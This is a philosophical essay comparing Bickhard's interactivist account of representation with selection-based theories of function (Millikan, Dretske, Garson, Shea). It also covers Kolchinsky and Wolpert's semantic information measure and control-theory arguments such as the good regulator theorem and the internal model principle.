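A weaker requirement is easier to defend: an animal that learns from its mistakes must be able to detect some of them, but not all. Fodor, Dretske and Millikan could all accept this and add a feedback mechanism to their theories. Bickhard would object that the animal can learn from the feedback that its action failed, but not that its state was false by their standards. But if his own standard is whether an action helps to maintain the animal, he has a similar problem, because the animal may not be able to learn that from the feedback either.

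Dretske can add that the history he relies on is the animal's own. Suppose a young jay eats a poisonous butterfly, vomits and afterwards avoids butterflies with that pattern. The bird can't consult this history now, but its past mistake affected it, and that effect explains why the pattern now controls what it does.

Millikan replies that a signal's meaning depends on what must be true for the systems that use it to do their job in the way that led natural selection to preserve them, not on what usually causes the signal. In the frog, these are the systems that snap, swallow and digest. They fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of the tongue, so the signal means that food is there, and it is false when a pellet triggers it. These systems are part of the frog, so the standard for error isn't merely a scientist's. Millikan's theory also makes it clear that the frog is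 wrong about the pellet, which Bickhard's theory does only if he gives up the idea that reaching E is enough.

Millikan's frog, however, might keep swallowing pellets without ever registering a mistake. Dretske gave a similar example of bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the version that philosophers discuss, northern bacteria follow the Earth's magnetic field down into deeper water, away from the oxygen that would poison them. If someone moves them to the southern hemisphere, the same mechanism takes them up to the surface, where they die. On Millikan's view, their magnets misrepresent the direction of safe water. Bickhard would call this only a functional error, because the bacteria have no indicated outcome that they could fail to reach.

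Bickhard concedes that Millikan and Dretske can account for representational error. His remaining objection to them, that history has no effects of its own in the present, is about functions in general. He does not concede that Fodor can account for error. He describes a molecule that carries signals between cells by binding to a receptor, and a poison that mimics it. The poison can act on the receptor only because the receptor responds to the normal molecule, and the dependence doesn't run the other way. Yet Bickhard sees only a malfunction here, not a false representation. This is a good counterexample if asymmetric dependence is supposed to be enough for meaning. It is also awkward for Vehkavaara, who finds minimal representation in a bacterium whose receptors work in much the same way.

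### How much does a system need to know?

Bickhard and Millikan both connect content with what an organism needs. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, offer a way to measure this connection. They cite Bickhard among the researchers who treat information as meaningful when a system uses it to maintain itself, and say such ideas had remained largely informal. Like Bickhard, they want a definition that doesn't depend on a system's history.

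As with *E. coli*, you can't tell from the number of bits whether a signal is useful to the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to go on existing. They measure how well the system persists, which they call its "viability". To find the semantic information, they compare the system's normal viability with what it would be if the correlation between the system and its environment were scrambled.

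Suppose that food lies to the left or the right of an animal with equal chance. The animal has an internal state, L or R, that always matches the food's location, and it goes where the state directs it. It has time for only one trip and survives only if it finds the food. There are then two possible situations, each with probability ½. The mutual information between the state *x* and the location *y* is

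$$I=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)p(y)}=2\times\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4}=1\text{ bit}.$$

Scrambling the correlation leaves L and R each present half the time, but they no longer match the food's location. All four combinations of state and location then have probability ¼, and the animal finds the food in two of them. Its chance of survival falls from 1 to 0.5, so the value of the information is 0.5.

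The amount of semantic information is a separate figure, the smallest amount of correlation that one can keep without reducing viability. Here there is only one distinction to keep or erase, and erasing it halves the animal's chance of survival, so the whole bit is semantic. If the animal also carried 1,000 bits about the arrangement of some pebbles, and these bits made no difference to its survival, it would carry 1,001 bits in total, but only one would be semantic.

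Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated a world with five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle, knows exactly where the food is, and can eat it from up to one place away. The food's location carries about 2.32 bits of information, but only about 1.37 of them are semantic. If the food is in any of the three middle places, the agent can eat at once, so it doesn't need to know which one.

They measure viability as the negative of the entropy of the system's state at the end of the period, rather than as the chance of survival. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over possible states. Suppose that the animal above ends in a single state if it lives, and in any of 1,024 equally likely states if it dies. With the correlation, its entropy is 0. Without it, the entropy is 6 bits, which is 1 bit for whether the animal lived plus half of the 10 bits for which state it is in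 if it died. The value of the information is therefore 6 bits, instead of the 0.5 obtained by using the chance of survival. More possible dead states would raise the value in bits without changing the chance of survival.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose entropy partly because it connects information with the energy needed to acquire it. They also point out that nobody can list all the arrangements of atoms that would count as a living *E. coli*. But they acknowledge that a system can have low entropy without being in a state that lets it survive. An animal that always died and froze into the same state would score as well as one that always lived.

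The measure separates some systems that natural self-interest groups together. Vehkavaara attributes an interest in lasting to both a hurricane and a bird that has hidden its food. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm sea would last about as well over the next hour, so it has little use for information about where it is. The bird would struggle to survive if moved to another forest, so it needs that information.

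The account explains error less well. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a system misrepresents the world when its information makes it less viable, as when a mutant bacterium senses food and swims away. In the left-or-right case, an animal that always went the wrong way would have no chance of survival with the correlation and a 0.5 chance without it, so the value of the information would be −0.5. But the animal's state L would still correlate perfectly with food on the left, so its information would be accurate and only its use of that information would be bad.

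This value also describes many cases together, while a mistake happens on a particular occasion. Their formula for single cases can identify such a mistake. If the animal's state is right nine times in ten, then on an occasion when it is in L and the food is on the right, the formula gives log₂(0.05/0.25), or about −2.3 bits, and the negative sign shows that the state is misleading. However, an observer has to calculate this number, so it isn't error that the animal can detect. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function, and that their framework sidesteps the question of internal representations.

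The most detailed application so far is by Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*. They simulated a forager that senses food within a certain distance, turns toward it and collects it once close enough. They measured viability as the forager's expected lifetime. They added noise to its sense of direction and ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels. Small errors had little effect on its expected lifetime, which fell steeply once errors passed a threshold. The threshold depends on how far the forager can sense and reach. If it can sense twice as far as it can reach, their formula allows an error of up to 30 degrees to either side, which requires about 2.6 bits of information about the food's direction. More precise information would add almost nothing to its expected lifetime.

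Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as belonging to the system, whereas Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist determines it. Other applications support the second description. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* applies the method to artificial cells that aren't alive, by assessing how well they complete predefined tasks. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) measures viability by the greatest amount of information a channel can carry. These measures may be useful in engineering, but they replace the system's own goal with an assigned one. *Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) goes further by counting information as meaningful if it has any causal influence on a system's future, whether or not it helps the system survive.

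The amount of information also doesn't determine what the information does for a system. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, constructed controllers with identical information profiles and opposite results. Similarly, a heater and a cooler that both come on when a room is cold would depend on the temperature in the same way, but the heater would warm the room while the cooler made it colder.

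### Failure or falsehood?

A car that won't start has failed, but it isn't false. The best explanation of why a frog's missed flick can also involve something false is that the indication is separate from the flick. If a hawk's shadow makes the frog dive instead, the frog never tests the link from F to E, but there is still a fact about whether a flick would have ended in E. If the frog had seen only a spot on a screen, the indication would have been false although no action had failed. No state of the car indicates in advance that it will start, so nothing about the car can be false in this way.

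An interaction can also fail without this kind of falsehood. A frog with a cramp in its tongue may miss a real fly within reach. Bickhard says that a failed interaction shows that at least one presupposition was false, but not which one. The missing E could be due to the world or to the tongue. To learn that it was wrong about the world, the frog would need a way to tell these causes apart, such as flicking at something else.

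Burge's distinction between practical success and accuracy has less force here than it had with the bacterium. If the content of an indication is that flicking here would end in E, then the indication is accurate exactly when flicking would succeed. Likewise, a locksmith's statement that a key will fit is accurate exactly when the key will fit. Someone who rejects the account therefore has to argue that this content is too thin to count as representation, or that the frog's wiring has no content.

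The second argument has some force, because a computer program can easily have the same structure. It can keep a list of available printers, check for the code that should arrive when a document has printed, and try another printer if the code doesn't arrive. Such a program has pointers and expected internal outcomes, and it uses failures to change what it does. Bickhard accepts that machines can have interactive representations. But his standard of success comes from self-maintenance, and the program doesn't maintain itself by printing. Like the thermostat, it would serve an assigned goal. If the program's indications still count as true or false, self-maintenance explains why the frog's indications matter to the frog, but not why they have truth conditions.

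### From "this will work here" to a toy block

A frog's indication that flicking its tongue will work here specifies very little about what is here. A fly, a moth or a suitable pellet could make it true. Bickhard regards this as an advantage, because he doesn't have to explain how the frog's brain singles out flies rather than small dark moving things. An animal can start with content that leaves most of the world unspecified and add distinctions as it needs them. But people have thoughts about particular objects, so he has to show how such thoughts could develop from indications.

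He starts from the fact that indications can branch and follow one another. If turning left would bring about a certain state, that state might indicate that a flick would then be possible. Many such links form a web of what the system could do and what each action would make possible next. Some of these links are conditional and remain in place when the system isn't using them.

Bickhard proposes that the most basic representation of an object is a stable pattern in this web, an idea he takes largely from Jean Piaget's work on how children develop. With a toy block, for example, a child can look at the red side, turn the block, look at the blue side, chew it or drop it. Each of these leaves the others available, perhaps after a few intermediate steps such as turning the block back or picking it up. The pattern also survives many other changes. The child can put the block in a toy box, leave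 the room and come back to the same possibilities, but burning or crushing the block would end them.

The child's web is an advance on "this will work here" because it includes things that aren't possible at the moment, such as chewing a block that is in the box, and connects them through something that stays the same. It also has what Vehkavaara found missing in the bacterium, a pattern that stays constant while the system's situation changes.

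But stable patterns aren't always objects. A room also offers a child views that lead to one another and are still there after a walk in the garden. To distinguish the block from the room, the web would have to include the ways the child can move the block relative to other things. That seems possible, but it is harder to see how the web could pick out one particular block. If someone replaced the block overnight with an exact copy, every interaction would go as before, so no indication would fail. The child would still be wrong to think it was the same block. Bickhard could add links that trace a block's path, but the child was asleep and would have no such links for that night.

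Bickhard sketches a similar account of how numbers are represented. If one subsystem repeats an action three times, a second subsystem that interacts with it could represent this threefold repetition, which is a property of the process and need not be a property of anything outside. Further levels could represent properties of the levels below them. He presents both sketches as reasons to think that the theory could be extended to all representation, and has since developed it into an account of persons in *The Whole Person* (2024). For the frog, he needs only that the link from F to E can be false and that the frog can sometimes find out.

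## Does function come from present self-maintenance or from past selection?

Ruth Millikan and Bickhard both define function without mentioning representation, then treat false representation as a special kind of functional failure. But Millikan thinks a part gets its function from what earlier parts of the same kind did, while Bickhard thinks it comes from what the organism needs now. Both assign the same function to a healthy kidney in a healthy animal, so we need unusual cases to tell the accounts apart.

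### What the selection account claims

Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, define historical functions in a way that covers most versions of the selection account. A trait has the function of producing an effect if it helped the organism's fairly recent ancestors survive and reproduce by producing that effect, and if this helps explain why the organism has the trait now.

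A cat's kidney therefore has the function of filtering blood because earlier cats' kidneys filtered blood, which is part of why this cat has kidneys. A diseased kidney has the same history, so it has the same function even if it no longer filters anything.

Most selection theorists add that the trait must have competed with alternatives. Suppose half the animals in a population have kidneys that filter well and leave three surviving offspring each, while the others leave two. If offspring inherit their parents' type of kidney, the share with good kidneys rises from 50% to 60% in the next generation and to about 69% in the one after. If the better kidneys are also heavier, the average kidney gets heavier too, but the extra weight didn't help the animals. Only the filtering explains why these kidneys spread, so filtering is their function and the weight is a side effect.

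The requirement that functions come from past selection answers a problem with an earlier theory. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait is there. Christopher Boorse replied with the example of a laboratory hose that leaks a gas that knocks out any scientist who tries to mend it. The leak is still there because it knocks out scientists, but knocking them out isn't its function. Garson (2017) says in *Against Organizational Functions* that Millikan and Karen Neander independently turned to natural selection. This rules out cases like the hose, because the leak has no ancestors that outcompeted other leaks.

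### A lion from nowhere

Suppose a lion comes into existence by chance, identical molecule for molecule to a lion in a zoo. Its heart pumps and its kidneys filter, but on the selection account none of its organs has a function, because it has no ancestors. Bickhard takes the example from Millikan and finds the result hard to accept.

He adds that evolution produces real cases of the same kind. The first bacterium with an enzyme that breaks down a new antibiotic survives because of that enzyme, but on the selection account, breaking down the antibiotic is not yet the enzyme's function. Many generations later, it is the function of an identical enzyme in an identical cell.

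Millikan accepts the conclusion about the lion. Her definition of "function" is theoretical, like the definition of water as H₂O, and she doesn't claim that it describes what people ordinarily mean by the word. Just as a different liquid could look and taste like water without being water, the lion's heart could pump blood without having the function of pumping it.

Neander defended the selection account differently, as an analysis of what modern biologists mean by "function". Critics pointed out that William Harvey understood the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. Neander could answer that Harvey's concept of function need not have been the same as that of modern biologists.

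The antibiotic case is easier for selection theorists, because they can distinguish between being useful and having a function. The first enzyme is useful, but if it stops working, the cell has only run out of luck. Its later descendants have the enzyme because it worked in their ancestors, so there is more reason to say that a broken copy has failed. The account doesn't specify how many generations this takes, and Artiga and Martínez accept that the boundary is vague. (Bickhard also argues that usefulness already involves a norm, which is a separate objection.)

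The lion is still awkward for the view that function comes from past selection. If a vet found a leaking valve in its heart, she would say the heart wasn't working properly, and learning where the lion came from wouldn't change her mind. This suggests that at least one ordinary concept of function doesn't depend on ancestry. But she knows how a lion's heart should work from studying ordinary lions, so the example doesn't show that this concept depends only on the animal in front of her.

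### Does history make any difference now?

Bickhard objects more generally that a part's history can affect what the part does only through its present state. He concludes in *A Process Model of the Emergence of Representation* that the selection account makes function "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effects of its own. The two lions would behave in exactly the same way even though, on that account, only one has organs with functions.

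Mossio and colleagues raise the related objection that if functions depend on history, attributing a function gives no information about how the present organism is organised.

Artiga and Martínez don't think this is a serious problem. A defective kidney has a function that it can't perform, so any theory that allows for defects must let a part's function differ from what the part can do. Garson gives a more positive answer in *Functions and Populations*. Biologists often attribute functions to explain why a trait exists, has a certain form or is common. Today's kidneys are among the effects of past selection.

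On selection theories, whether an organ has a function depends on its past, just as whether a stone is a fossil does. Erosion could carve a stone into the exact shape of a fossil shell, and both would sink at the same speed. But only the fossil is evidence of a dead animal, and we would be wrong to drop the word "fossil" just because it describes a stone's past. Bickhard can accept this and still say, correctly, that explaining where an organ came from doesn't explain what it does, but selection theorists never claimed that it did.

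Bickhard's own account also lets identical parts differ in function. An exact copy of a living dog's heart would have no function in a museum jar, though the dog's heart has one. Bickhard can reply that the dog's other organs depend on its heart, and that this dependence has effects now. So he objects only to functions that depend on the past, and accepts functions that depend on something else outside the part.

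That narrower objection has some force when applied to how an animal uses its own errors, because a frog can't learn from its ancestry that it has missed a fly. It is weaker as an objection to historical functions in general. The dog's need for blood has effects, but calling the pumping a "function" adds no further effect, and the same is true of the kidney.

### Salmon, semen and stings

Reproduction is a harder problem for Bickhard than for Millikan. If functions are contributions to an organism's own survival, it is hard to see how spawning could be a function for a Pacific salmon, which dies soon afterwards. On Millikan's selection account, spawning easily counts as a function, because only salmon that spawned left descendants.

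Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, explain why semen is a difficult case for the organisational account. On that account, a part has a function only if it helps to maintain the organisation that maintains it. A father's body produces semen, but the semen doesn't keep him alive. It helps to produce a child, whose body didn't make the semen, so the semen doesn't meet the condition in either body.

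The philosopher Craig Delancey responded by splitting the definition in two. Some parts have functions because they help to sustain themselves within one organism, and others because they help to produce new parts of the same type in another organism. The split definition gives the right answers, but it implies two kinds of function, while biologists seem to recognise only one.

Wayne Christensen and Bickhard instead counted lineages and species as self-maintaining systems. On their view, semen serves a system larger than the father. Delancey objected that a species has no clear boundary or stable form and is hard to see as the right kind of system. The same objection applies to Vehkavaara's suggestion that a salmon's line of descent is the system whose survival matters.

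Saborido and colleagues try to keep a single definition without relying on species. An organism replaces its material and may change its form completely as it develops, but we still treat it as one organisation because each stage passes its organisation on to the next through a material connection. Reproduction does the same, since part of the parent becomes part of the offspring. They conclude that parent and offspring belong to one longer-lasting organisation, which produces semen and continues by means of it. That organisation survives in the salmon's young after the salmon dies.

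Parent and offspring are materially connected, so there is a physical basis for treating them as one organisation. But organisations that reproduce also branch. A salmon lays thousands of eggs, and the young compete with one another. If they all continue the same organisation, a fish that takes its sibling's food both helps and harms that organisation.

Saborido and colleagues also say that whether to look at one organism or at parent and offspring together is a matter of "zooming", which depends on what one wants to explain. This seems to make the definition depend on an observer, which Bickhard wanted to avoid. A better answer is that both organisations exist, whichever one a biologist studies, and that spawning maintains the organisation of parent and offspring but destroys that of the parent. Bickhard already accepts that a process can be good for one system and bad for another. But then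 there is no single answer to whether spawning is a success for the salmon.

Sterile workers don't fit the parent-and-offspring solution. A worker honeybee usually dies if she stings a mammal, and she rarely has young to continue her organisation. The natural organisational reply is that the colony is the relevant system, because workers defend it and it raises more workers with stings. This is plausible for honeybees, whose colonies have a clear division of labour, but it requires yet another kind of self-maintaining system.

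The selection account doesn't require the colony to be a system. A worker's ancestors were queens and the males that mated with them, and the stings of earlier workers protected their reproduction. Artiga and Martínez require that a trait helped an organism's ancestors, but the ancestors need not have had the trait themselves. They also cite greylag geese, whose calls stop their young from trying to fly too early. The calls don't help the parent survive, but they help explain why geese that make them exist.

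### Lucky accidents

Suppose a man goes to hospital because of a painful kidney stone, and a scan happens to reveal an early tumour. The stone has saved his life, and his body, a self-maintaining system, produced it. The stone therefore seems to meet the organisational conditions for having a function.

Bickhard acknowledges that accidental contributions are a challenge, but his distinction between serving a function and having one gives him a reasonable answer. The stone served a function on this occasion, but it never had one, because no other process in the body depended on there being a stone. If it had caused no pain, nothing would have malfunctioned.

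Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, are less able to give this answer, because they define having a function and serving it together. They also allow that a trait could perform a function only once in the history of life, so they can't exclude the kidney stone because the event was rare. They could deny that the benefit counts because it depended on doctors. But a chick's cry also depends on another animal, and it has the function of bringing a parent. The selection account easily excludes the stone, because no ancestor's kidney stones helped kidney stones to spread.

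### Harmful traits that keep themselves going

Boorse's example of obesity is a problem for any theory that derives functions from persistence alone. Obesity can make someone less active, and inactivity can maintain obesity, but obesity doesn't have the function of maintaining itself.

Gerhard Schlosser, who developed an early organisational account, tried to exclude such cases by requiring complexity. On his account, a trait has a function only if it can bring about its own continuation in different ways as circumstances change, and the leaking hose can only release gas. Mossio and colleagues instead require differentiation, where distinct parts contribute to self-maintenance in distinct ways.

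Garson argues that panic disorder meets both requirements. On the psychologist David Clark's theory, a panic attack begins when someone misinterprets a bodily sensation, for example when she feels light-headed during yoga and thinks she is having a heart attack. Her fear produces more sensations, which make her more afraid. Afterwards she watches her body more closely, so she notices more sensations that could start another attack. She also avoids yoga, so she never learns that it was harmless. Her vigilance, false beliefs and avoidance contribute in different ways, and together they keep the disorder going. Yet it seems wrong to say that vigilance has the function of causing panic attacks.

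An organisational theorist can reply that the relevant system is the person, whom the disorder doesn't help. Garson answers that the theory is supposed to cover any system with the right organisation, and that its defenders apply it even to ecosystems. Those defenders therefore need a reason to exclude the disorder. Being part of a person isn't a sufficient reason, since a cell is part of a person too.

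Organisational theorists could also accept that vigilance has a function for the disorder but not for the person. Garson himself attributes functions to parts of a tumour that help the tumour persist and grow, so this is less strange than it sounds. He objects that persistence alone, however complex, is the wrong kind of evidence for a function. Organisational theorists could answer, as Millikan does about the lion, that a good theory may overrule some of our intuitions.

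That answer is a bigger problem for Vehkavaara. If the disorder counts as a self-maintaining system far from equilibrium, he would have to say that it has a natural self-interest. He could deny that it is a separate system, because only the person's metabolism keeps it far from equilibrium. But he would have to explain why a tumour, which also depends on the patient's blood, has a self-interest when a panic disorder doesn't.

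Saborido and colleagues treat cancer differently from Vehkavaara. They say that theories like Schlosser's, which define function by whether a trait reproduces itself, could wrongly attribute functions to cancerous growths. Their own theory defines function by what maintains the whole organism, so it excludes these growths. This gives the right result for medicine, but only if we have already chosen the patient, not the tumour, as the system.

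The selection account can also attribute functions to things that harm their bearers. Some male mice carry a stretch of DNA that spreads by disabling sperm that lack it, and two copies can make a male sterile. Selection has favoured disabling those sperm, so this seems to be the DNA's function, though it doesn't benefit the mouse. Selection theorists therefore also have to specify whose function they mean.

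### Organs that fail

Artiga and Martínez think malfunction puts organisational theorists in a dilemma. If a part has a function only while it contributes to the system, a part that fails has no function and so can't malfunction. If a part can have a function without contributing, its function doesn't depend on what it does now, and organisational theorists can no longer criticise the selection account for separating function from current activity.

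Bickhard escapes the dilemma in simple cases such as the stopped heart, because he bases a part's function on what the rest of the body needs now. But this works only if something else in the body depends on the part. In someone blind from birth, the other senses and habits have developed without sight, so there may be no other process that depends on the eyes working. That makes it hard for Bickhard to say that the eyes have failed.

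Mossio and colleagues could compare a person blind from birth with other members of a class, most of whom can see. They would then need a reason to choose that class over the class of people blind from birth. Common descent would provide one, but it would bring history back into the account.

Descent alone would also give the wrong answer for Mexican cavefish, which evolved from fish that could see. Their embryos start to form eyes, which then degenerate. If we judged cavefish by their sighted relatives, we would have to call them all defective. The selection account avoids this conclusion by counting only fairly recent selection, since sight has not helped the cavefish's ancestors for a very long time. So it can explain how functions end as well as how they begin, though "fairly recent" is vague.

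### Are they really two accounts?

Artiga and Martínez go further and argue that the organisational account is itself a historical account. Their example is a donkey's semen. On the view of Saborido and colleagues, the semen has a function because it helps to maintain an organisation that also produces it. But this particular semen can't have helped to produce itself. It exists because semen helped earlier donkeys to reproduce, which is how a historical account would explain it.

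They then extend the argument to the heart. Donkeys' hearts have also helped the lineage continue, and the lineage has produced more hearts. If semen gets its function from the lineage, there seems to be no good reason for hearts to get theirs from the individual donkey.

They also think the organisational account has to identify parts in a strange way. If the semen that maintains the organisation must be the same semen that the organisation maintains, then all the semen in a line of donkeys has to count as one scattered thing, an idea they call "outlandish".

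Mossio and Saborido reply that the argument rests on a misunderstanding of closure, the mutual dependence of a system's parts. In their simple example, the heart supports the lungs at one moment, the lungs support the heart at the next, and the heart then supports the lungs again. Strictly, this is a chain in time that never returns to its starting point. We get a circle only by treating the earlier and later heart as the same and ignoring when each contribution happened.

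They say that semen, too, doesn't need a past record of success to have a function, although an observer needs time to see the pattern repeat. Its contribution can come before or after whatever maintains it. The larger organisation isn't a lineage, because a lineage consists of parents and offspring, while closure consists only of relations of dependence. They accept that semen from different generations counts as the same functional trait, and say we identify a heart at different times in the same way.

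Suppose a lion and a lioness come into existence by chance and mate. On the selection account, the lion's semen has no function, because it has no relevant history. On Mossio and Saborido's account, it can have a function, because the couple's male cubs will grow up to produce semen too. Since the two accounts disagree about this case, Artiga and Martínez are wrong to treat one as a version of the other.

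But suppose that neither the chance lion nor his double in the zoo ever mates. The zoo lion's testes still belong to a pattern that runs back through his ancestors, while the chance lion's belong to no such pattern, past or future. If only actual patterns count, the zoo lion's testes have a function and the chance lion's don't, although the animals are identical. Bickhard found a very similar result unacceptable in the selection account.

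Mossio and Saborido can avoid this problem because they say their theory also covers what would happen. The chance lion's testes would help to continue the pattern if he had a mate. His history is then irrelevant, but the function depends on a possible contribution rather than an actual one. The organisational account can therefore avoid being historical, but doing so weakens its claim that functions depend on what a system is actually doing.

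Garson (2018), in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, argues that this problem is general because all supposedly ahistorical theories rely on history somewhere. For example, one defines an organ's function by what is statistically typical, and another relies on a species' natural habitat. Conley (2025) responds to Garson's argument in *Functions and History*.

A theory can use descent to decide which animals to compare without holding that selection sets the standard for how a trait should work. An organisational theorist might need to know about ancestry to account for the person blind from birth, but it doesn't follow that eyes are supposed to see because natural selection favoured sight.

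### Shea's mixed view

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea does not choose between selection and survival. He is interested in functions that help to explain representation, which he calls "task functions", so he concentrates more on the outcomes of behaviour than on organs.

An outcome must meet two conditions to be a task function. The system must produce it robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Something must also have stabilised the outcome, so that its past effects help explain why the system still produces it. Natural selection can stabilise an outcome, as can learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to the individual organism's survival. Shea also allows deliberate design to take the place of stabilisation, so machines can have task functions.

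A squirrel that digs up buried nuts meets both conditions. It can find them from different starting points and under leaves or snow. Selection favoured squirrels that recovered their food, this squirrel has learned where to look in a particular garden, and last week's nuts helped keep it alive. Any one of these would be enough to stabilise the outcome.

Shea's view handles several of the difficult cases well. Natural selection explains why spawning and stinging are functions although they kill the animal. The kidney stone has no task function because its benefit was a single accident. The chance lion has no task functions at first, but it acquires them as it learns and as its successful behaviour keeps it alive. It is still odd to say that the lion has no functions for its first few minutes, but much less odd than to say that it lives for ten years without any.

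Panic disorder is less straightforward. Someone who leaves a crowded shop during a panic attack feels relief, which makes her more likely to leave next time. Learning has stabilised her escape, so Shea should probably count getting out of the shop as a task function, even though the habit makes her life worse. That seems acceptable, because she is trying to get out, but it doesn't follow that the panic attacks themselves have a function.

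Garson has broadened the selection account in a similar way. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter* (2020), his "generalized selected effects" theory treats natural selection as one kind of selective process. Trial-and-error learning can be another, when some behaviours survive at the expense of others. Shea goes further by including survival, because an outcome can help keep an animal alive even if it never competed with an alternative.

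Shea takes less from the organisational account than this suggests. He counts contributions to survival only in organisms, so a candle flame doesn't qualify. The outcome must also have already helped the organism survive, so all three forms of stabilisation depend on the past, and Bickhard could object to each of them. But the objection is weaker when the history is the animal's own, as it was for the jay that learned to avoid poisonous butterflies.

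Shea also counts learning as a source of functions. If an animal learns from feedback only because it represents some outcomes as good, then functions that come from learning already depend on representation. But food or relief could strengthen a behaviour directly, without any state that represents their value. Anyone who wants to explain all representation in terms of function has to show that at least some learning works that way, or else begin with functions that come from selection or survival.

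## What speaks for the view that goals must be represented?

Bickhard needs only one example of a goal that nothing in the system represents, so his opponents need an argument that covers every goal. Control theory seems to offer one, because several of its theorems appear to show that any regulator must contain a model.

### Is every good regulator a model?

The best-known of these theorems comes from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, the cyberneticist whose idea of variety Bickhard borrowed. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that a regulator must model what it regulates. They concluded that a brain, so far as it succeeds as a regulator for its owner's survival, must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

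Suppose the weather outside a greenhouse is cold or hot with equal chance. On cold days the regulator turns on a heater, which brings the greenhouse to 20 °C. On hot days it opens the vents half the time, which gives 20 °C, and lowers the blinds half the time, which gives 23 °C. The greenhouse is then at 20 °C on three-quarters of days and at 23 °C on the rest. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lower the less they vary:

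$$H(Z)=-\sum_k p(z_k)\log_2 p(z_k)=0.81\text{ bits}.$$

If the regulator opens the vents on every hot day, the temperature never varies and the entropy falls to zero.

The proof generalises this example. If a regulator responds to the same event in ways that lead to different outcomes, it can always lower the entropy by favouring the response with the likelier outcome. So when the entropy is as low as possible, all the regulator's responses to a given event lead to the same outcome. One can then keep just one response to each event, and the resulting mapping from events to responses is the "model".

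Conant and Ashby acknowledge that this covers only the simplest of the best regulators. If the vents and the blinds both gave 20 °C, a regulator that tossed a coin to choose between them would work perfectly, but it wouldn't be a mapping from weather to action. The mapping can also be trivial. If the greenhouse stayed at 20 °C in any weather without help, a regulator that never did anything would count as a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues object in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that such a policy is no evidence of a model.

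Another gap matters more for Bickhard. Conant and Ashby start with a set of good outcomes, but their proof replaces it with low entropy, and a regulator that froze the greenhouse every day would achieve zero entropy. The theorem therefore relates the regulator's actions to the weather and doesn't require any part of the regulator to represent the goal of 20 °C.

### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham's internal model principle, from the mid-1970s, looks like a stronger argument that goals must be represented. Informally, the principle is that a good controller contains a model of whatever generates the signals it is supposed to track (Wonham 2018, *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*).

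A motor can turn a telescope to follow a star across the sky. If the motor's speed depends only on the gap between the telescope and the star, the telescope will always lag behind, because the motor would stop if the gap closed. To follow the star exactly, the motor's controller has to generate a steady motion that matches the star's and use the gap only for corrections. The star's position is the telescope's target, so the controller seems to contain a model of its goal.

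The telescope controller's internal model describes how the target moves, but nothing in the model specifies that the telescope should follow the target. In Wonham's proof, the theorist specifies at the start the set of states in which tracking is perfect. The proof shows that the controller copies the behaviour of the outside source, but not that it also contains a copy of that set.

The principle also rests on strong assumptions. Wonham's simplest version assumes that tracking eventually becomes perfect from any starting state, that the outside world drives the controller only when there is an error, and that the controller can detect the source's state through this connection. Francis and Wonham's original result for linear systems required regulation to survive changes in the system being controlled. Some condition of this kind is necessary because, as Sontag points out in *Adaptation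 and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, a system whose output is always zero is perfectly regulated but contains no model.

### What does a bacterium model?

*E. coli* meets the principle's conditions better than the windowless room does, because it responds to a change in sugar and then returns to its usual rate of tumbling. Uri Alon and colleagues had found that this adaptation stays precise even when the amounts of the proteins involved change greatly. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) attributed this robustness to integral feedback, which adds up errors over time, and argued that perfect adaptation can't be robust without some form of it.

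The methyl tags on the receptors do the adding up. In a simplified version,

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=k(a_0-a),$$

where *m* is the number of tags, *a* is the activity of the enzyme CheA, and *a*₀ is its usual activity. The number of tags stops changing only when *a* equals *a*₀, however much sugar there is. Since stronger sugar requires more tags to restore the usual activity, the number of tags in a fully adapted cell corresponds to the concentration outside.

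Sontag explains why this counts as an internal model. A constant signal *u* obeys the equation *du/dt* = 0, and an integrator with no error to add up obeys the same equation, so it can generate any constant signal. In this technical sense the bacterium "models" a constant concentration, though this is a very limited model of the world. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) notes that disciplines differ significantly in what they mean by an internal model.

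The best candidate for a represented goal is *a*₀. Suppose one enzyme adds six tags a minute, and another removes one tag a minute for every ten units of CheA activity. Then *dm/dt* = 6 − 0.1*a*, which is the same as 0.1(60 − *a*), so *a*₀ is 60. But the cell doesn't store the number 60 or subtract anything from it. The two enzymes work at equal rates when the activity is 60. Iglesias (2013), in *Systems Biology*, describes a simplified signalling network whose set point is likewise a ratio of two rate constants. If such a ratio counted as representing the goal, the fixed contact of a thermostat with no dial would also count as representing its goal.

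It can also be unclear whether a system uses its internal model. In another network that Iglesias describes, a stimulus increases both a response and a substance that suppresses the response. The two effects cancel, so the response returns to its old level without any obvious feedback. Theorists can still find an integrator in this network, but only by rewriting its equations in new variables. A quantity such as the temperature of a gas can be real without belonging to any single part. But before saying that the network uses the integrator as a model, one would want to know whether anything in the network responds to it.

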